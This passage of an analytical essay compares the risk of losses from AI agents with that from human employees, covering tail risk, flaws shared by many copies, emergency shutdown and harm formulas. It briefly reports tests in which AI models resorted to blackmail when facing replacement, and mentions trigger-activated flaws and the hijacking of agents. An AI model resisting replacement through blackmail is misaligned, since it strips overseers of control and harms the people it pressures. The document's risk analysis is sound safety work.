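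The law firm DLA Piper (2025) makes a similar comparison. It discusses tests in which some models took extreme actions when they faced replacement, and remarks that the temptation for employees to use immoral means is "nothing new". Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. Radical Compliance's *Oh Boy* (2025) asks how to apply anti-fraud methods to agents. With employees, these methods aim to reduce the pressure to cheat, the excuses for it and the opportunities, and the article considers them already tricky to apply to people.

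All of this is advice about controls. A firm would need a separate argument to justify accepting an agent because it causes smaller losses on average than an employee does.

### The argument for tolerating a known loss

Firms accept some theft and error by employees because, past a certain point, another auditor or approval step costs more than it saves. Settlements with customers, for example, cost American firms about $700 per financial adviser a year. If an agent could do the same work with $300 a year in settlements, a firm with 1,000 advisers would save $400,000 a year by switching. Refusing to switch because the agent might do something terrible would hold it to a standard that no employee meets. The firm would also still face the risk of disaster, because one of its human staff could be another Leeson or Kerviel.

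In the 2019 Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson gave the argument a more general basis. In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Economists have long studied what principals lose because they cannot see everything their agents know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the amount of activity. More capable agents would then cause greater total losses, but no greater loss per unit of value they produce.

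Hanson also points out that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still typically predict modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would be better off with less capable ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to show why.

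Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019) with a list of child monarchs whose advisers overthrew them. One was Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, whose main administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study settings where strong institutions punish gross betrayal. The modest losses they find may therefore reflect the institutions as much as the agents.

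A commenter objected that the list proves little unless one knows how often advisers deposed adult monarchs. Another thought Hanson had addressed whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, when the real worry was whether at least one would be. More capable agents might accomplish more when they succeed and do more damage when they fail, so the average could improve while disasters became more likely.

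Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, concluded that the economic models provide little evidence either way. Most of the models assume that principals can enforce contracts, and their results are sensitive to such assumptions. They also measure what agents gain while doing a job, but leave out what agents might later do with the wealth and influence they accumulate. Hanson objected that critics could say much the same of any economic theory. That is a fair defence of the theory, but models that assume enforceable contracts are still not good evidence about agents that may escape enforcement.

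### Where the average is enough

The average is a good guide when losses are small, numerous and independent. Suppose an agent handles a million refund requests a year, cannot lose more than $50 on any of them, and loses an average of 50 cents per request through errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the recorded average is off by more than 10 cents is less than one in 1,000, however the losses are distributed within the $50 limit. The firm can compare the agent's average with that of its clerks and choose the cheaper option.

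Tail estimates are also unstable, which is partly why bank regulators went back to a ten-year average. But that instability is a reason to prefer the average only if something keeps the tail from affecting it. Otherwise the true average depends on the same unknown tail.

A firm that insures against large losses can add the premium to its average loss and worry less about the tail. However, policies for AI agents may leave out the losses that matter most. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet cover, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplies the model. Such a policy would cover agents' separate errors but not a flaw they all share. Past losses may also be a poor basis for premiums. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a loss record from a year ago describes agents that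 could handle tasks only about an eighth as long.

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose fears Hanson was criticising, has described more exactly when averages are enough. His *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can then correct it before it does anything irreversible.

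His formal definition uses three quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can cost compared with any other choice. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The third, T, is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that does what people want, to be at most about

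ρ × k × √T.

Dividing by T gives a limit of ρk/√T on the average shortfall per decision, and this limit shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose that ρ is $100, k is 100 and the formula's unspecified constant is 1. The average shortfall is then at most $10 after a million decisions and at most $1 after 100 million. If a single decision could lose $50 million, the limit after a million decisions would be $5 million per decision, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

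Such limits can be proved for some simple learning problems, but Christiano has only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can get worse through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

He calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and admits that it is harder to define. For an employer, a job is high-stakes if a worker can do ruinous or irreversible harm before anyone steps in. The stakes depend as much on the job as on whether a person or a machine does it. A refund clerk with a $50 limit has a low-stakes job, but Kerviel's was high-stakes, and an average loss per trader would have been a poor benchmark for it even when only people did such work.

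### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

Limiting the loss each worker can cause is not enough if all the workers can fail together. Suppose one firm has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. A second firm uses 1,000 copies of an AI model. The copies share a flaw with a 1% chance per year of making them all fail, at a cost of $100,000 each.

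Both firms expect to lose $1 million a year. The first expects ten losses of $100,000, and the second has a 1% chance of losing $100 million.

In the worst 1% of years, the first firm's employees cause an average of about 19 losses, so its expected shortfall is about $1.9 million. For the second firm, the worst 1% of years are those in which the flaw causes losses, so its expected shortfall is $100 million.

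An analyst who compared the firms' records would usually conclude the opposite, that the copies were much safer. Over ten years, the employees would almost certainly cost several million dollars, while there is a 90% chance that the copies would cost nothing.

Suppose that each firm has $20 million of capital. The employees would have to cause 200 losses in one year to wipe it out, which is practically impossible. The flaw would cause a loss of five times the second firm's capital, and it has about a 10% chance of causing this loss within ten years and a 26% chance within thirty. The average of $1 million a year is correct across a large number of such firms, but a firm that goes bankrupt in its third year doesn't get the many low-loss years that would have offset the bad one.

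Its shareholders may not worry enough about this. They can lose only their $20 million, so the flaw costs them an average of $200,000 a year, and creditors, customers or taxpayers bear the other $800,000. To the shareholders, the copies seem to cost a fifth as much as the employees.

Using more than one model reduces the danger, and Nadella recommends that no important outcome depend on a single model. The table shows the same 1,000 jobs divided among different numbers of models, each with an independent flaw that has a 1% chance of striking each year.

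| Models | Copies of each | Chance that at least one flaw strikes in a year | Expected annual loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 500 | 2% | $1 million | $50.5 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | $1 million | $14.4 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost 100% | $1 million | $1.9 million |

The last row matches the employees' case, but no firm could find 1,000 unrelated models. Even two models from different companies may share weaknesses if their developers used similar data and methods.

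Real cases lie between the two extremes. Employees' losses can also share a cause, as the sales targets at Wells Fargo did, and many of an agent's errors affect only one task. But even a small shared risk can greatly increase the expected shortfall. If only a twentieth of each copy's 1% risk came from the shared flaw, and the rest were independent, the expected shortfall would still be about $7 million, more than three times that of the employees.

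### What keeps human losses down

Average losses from employees depend on both their honesty and the restraints placed on them. The law professor Noam Kolt examines incentives, monitoring and enforcement in *Governing AI Agents* (2026). He argues that these restraints might not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

Punishment is the clearest example. Crundwell and Hanes were each sentenced to about twenty years or more in prison, and the prospect of prison presumably deters some people. An agent cannot go to prison, although the company that built or used it may have to pay damages. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post argued that threats and contracts matter less for AI because developers can set a system's motives directly. Doing so reliably would be a great advantage, but the blackmail tests suggest that simple instructions are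 not enough.

Most employees also lack the access to cause a very large loss. Firms often divide a sensitive task so that the person who requests a payment cannot approve it. Leeson escaped this kind of check because he ran his own back office. The division offers much less protection if copies of the same model do both jobs, because the flaw that produces a bad request may also lead to its approval. For this reason, Nadella thinks no model should be responsible for verifying its own work.

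An AI agent could also cause losses faster than an employee. Hanes sent ten transfers over 39 days, and Crundwell stole for 21 years before a colleague noticed. An agent could order ten transfers in seconds, which would leave no time for a colleague to become suspicious.

Some restraints could work better on agents than on people. Hanes's staff broke the bank's transfer limits because he was their boss, but payment software would enforce a limit regardless of rank. An employer can also record everything an agent does, while few employees would accept being monitored that closely. Nadella wants such controls kept outside the model, where it cannot change them. An agent may therefore face weaker or stronger restraints than an employee, depending on what the employer has built. The employee average applies to the agent only if the restraints on both are about equally effective.

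### Stopping every copy at once

A good reply to the thousand-copies example is that a test that reveals the flaw in one copy reveals it in all of them. One correction can then fix every copy, and one command can stop them all, whereas no employer could retrain 1,000 people overnight. Nadella calls for an emergency brake that lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task.

Stopping the agents quickly enough would reverse the comparison. If the second firm stops every copy after the first 20 failures, the flaw costs $2 million instead of $100 million. The firm's expected shortfall is then about the same as the employees', and its expected annual loss falls to $20,000, a fiftieth of theirs.

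Whether this is realistic depends on how quickly the copies fail. If the failures are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, the twentieth comes after about ten minutes, and an alert manager might stop the rest. If all the copies fail within a minute, the twentieth comes after about one second, and only an automatic brake could stop the rest. The firm must also be able to see the failures. It would soon notice missing money, but bad financial advice might look normal for months while every copy gave it to customers.

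Testing has a similar limit. If the flaw appears only on a certain date or in response to an attacker's message, the firm would learn no more about it from testing all 1,000 copies under ordinary conditions than from testing one.

Corrections can also introduce new flaws, and updating every copy at once puts them all at risk. The firm can reduce this risk by trying each update on ten copies first. A flaw that appeared immediately would then cost $1 million, but one that appeared only after the trial would still reach the other 990 copies.

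### Multiplying probability, severity and reach

Two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, have proposed a formula for the harm that agents cause. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt it from bank lending. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would then lose, and the amount owed. The version for agents is

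expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

1. The probability is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before a person reviews the work.
2. The severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the firm cannot undo. The share it can undo is the chance of detecting the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of then repairing it.
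3. The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts, records or dollars.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each step and takes 100 steps between reviews. The probability of at least one harmful action is about 9.5%. The harm is $50 per account, but the firm detects 80% of such cases in time and repairs 75% of those. This undoes 60% of the harm, leaving a severity of $20 per account. If the agent can reach 1,000 accounts, the expected harm between reviews is about $1,900.

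With this formula, a firm can identify three useful changes: reviewing the work more often, making actions easier to reverse, and restricting the agent's access. Doubling the steps between reviews to 200 raises the probability to 18.1%. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, this kind of increase is slightly less than proportional, although they describe it as more than proportional.

A firm that multiplies the averages of the three factors assumes that the factors are independent, but Nagaraj and Lee warn that they often are not. An attacker who takes over an agent may at the same time make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the firm and extend the agent's access. In a simulation where attacks affected 3% of episodes, multiplying the three averages gave an expected loss of $838, while the true figure was $1,775. Attacks also caused 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

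Expected harm is still an average, so Nagaraj and Lee also set separate limits on expected shortfall and the probability of irreversible disasters.

They also argue that detection and repair cannot make an agent acceptable if it can cause large irreversible losses. The firm has to make those losses impossible, for example by not letting the agent send payments that the firm cannot recall. In one of their simulations, irreversible losses alone brought the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes) to about $148,000, compared with a limit of $2,500.

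This conclusion assumes that human review never stops an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review sometimes stops one. If reviewers blocked 99% of these actions before they took effect, the $148,000 would fall to about $1,500, which is within the limit. Whether the loss stays within the limit therefore depends on how reliable the review is, and at Heartland it stopped none of Hanes's ten transfers.

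The blast radius covers what one agent can reach, so Nagaraj and Lee model groups of agents separately. They prove that using more agents does not dilute the risk from a shared flaw. In their formula for very large groups, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M × p/(1 − τ) + μ,

where M is the loss per agent when the flaw strikes, p is the chance that it does, 1 − τ is the share of worst outcomes, and μ is the average loss from independent errors. For the thousand copies, M is $100,000, p and 1 − τ are both 1%, and μ is zero. The result is $100,000 per copy, or $100 million in total.

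Nagaraj and Lee overstate the case when they say that a group of agents sharing a model gets essentially no benefit from diversification. In their own simulation, the capital needed to cover a bad outcome was $2,245 for a single agent, $782 per agent for 256 agents that shared a model, and $153 per agent for 256 independent agents. Agents that shared a model were therefore about five times as expensive to cover as independent agents, but only about a third as expensive as a single agent.

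Failures can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose each agent can pass a problem to an average of eight others, with a 10% chance of passing it to each. Each affected agent then passes it to 0.8 others on average, and the average outbreak dies out after about five agents. If the chance is 15%, each passes it to 1.2 others on average, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of all agents. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit that to about 3% of all agents. These figures assume random connections between agents, but in a real firm many agents might depend on one central tool.

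Using different models may not remove the shared risk either. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with different models and independent errors can still fail together if they react more strongly to one another under stress, as investors do in a panic.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that all the numbers in these simulations are illustrative. Their work shows which quantities a firm would need to know, but nobody has yet measured them well for real agents.

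### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would look at employees and agents with the same tasks and access. It should count losses per task, because one agent may do the work of many people. Suppose an employee handles 5,000 claims a year and causes $500 of losses, while an agent handles 500,000 claims and causes $10,000. The agent causes twenty times the employee's losses, but only a fifth as much per claim.

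The benchmark for employee losses should include honest mistakes as well as misconduct. In the 2008 survey of bank losses, processing errors cost about four times as much as internal fraud, so comparing all of an agent's failures with only employees' dishonesty would make the agent look worse by comparison. For most jobs, there are no employee figures to use yet, because neither the fraud surveys nor the bank databases include losses per task.

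The comparison should also cover the whole range of losses, because the same agent can look safer than staff in one part of the range and more dangerous in another. In the invented example below, staff and agents each handle a million tasks a year.

| | Staff | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of $100 | 20,000 a year | 2,000 a year |
| Losses of $10,000 | 100 a year | 10 a year |
| Losses of $10 million | One every 50 years | One every 5 years |
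| Expected annual loss | $3.2 million | $2.3 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | $13 million | $22 million |

The agents cause 90% fewer incidents and cost 28% less on average, but their bad years are much worse. A firm that could easily survive losing $22 million might reasonably choose the agents, but a firm with $15 million of capital probably should not. This pattern is plausible, since the public record suggests that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones become more expensive.

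The firm would have to use tests and other firms' losses to estimate how often $10 million losses occur, and say how uncertain the estimate is. It should also report the largest loss a worker or agent could cause with its current access, which requires no loss history.

The firm should calculate expected shortfall for the entire workforce or group of agents, because adding up figures for individual agents does not show whether they fail together. For the same reason, it should report how many of its agents share a model, supplier or tool. It could then test what happens when that shared part fails, in line with Nadella's advice to test the whole system continuously, including failures and attacks.

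Finally, the comparison has to describe the controls. If staff need a second signature for payments above $10,000 and the agent does not, the difference in losses may come from the signature requirement rather than from the worker. The firm could test this by running the agent with and without that control. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, since Nagaraj and Lee point out that an update can alter the probability, severity and reach of failures at once.
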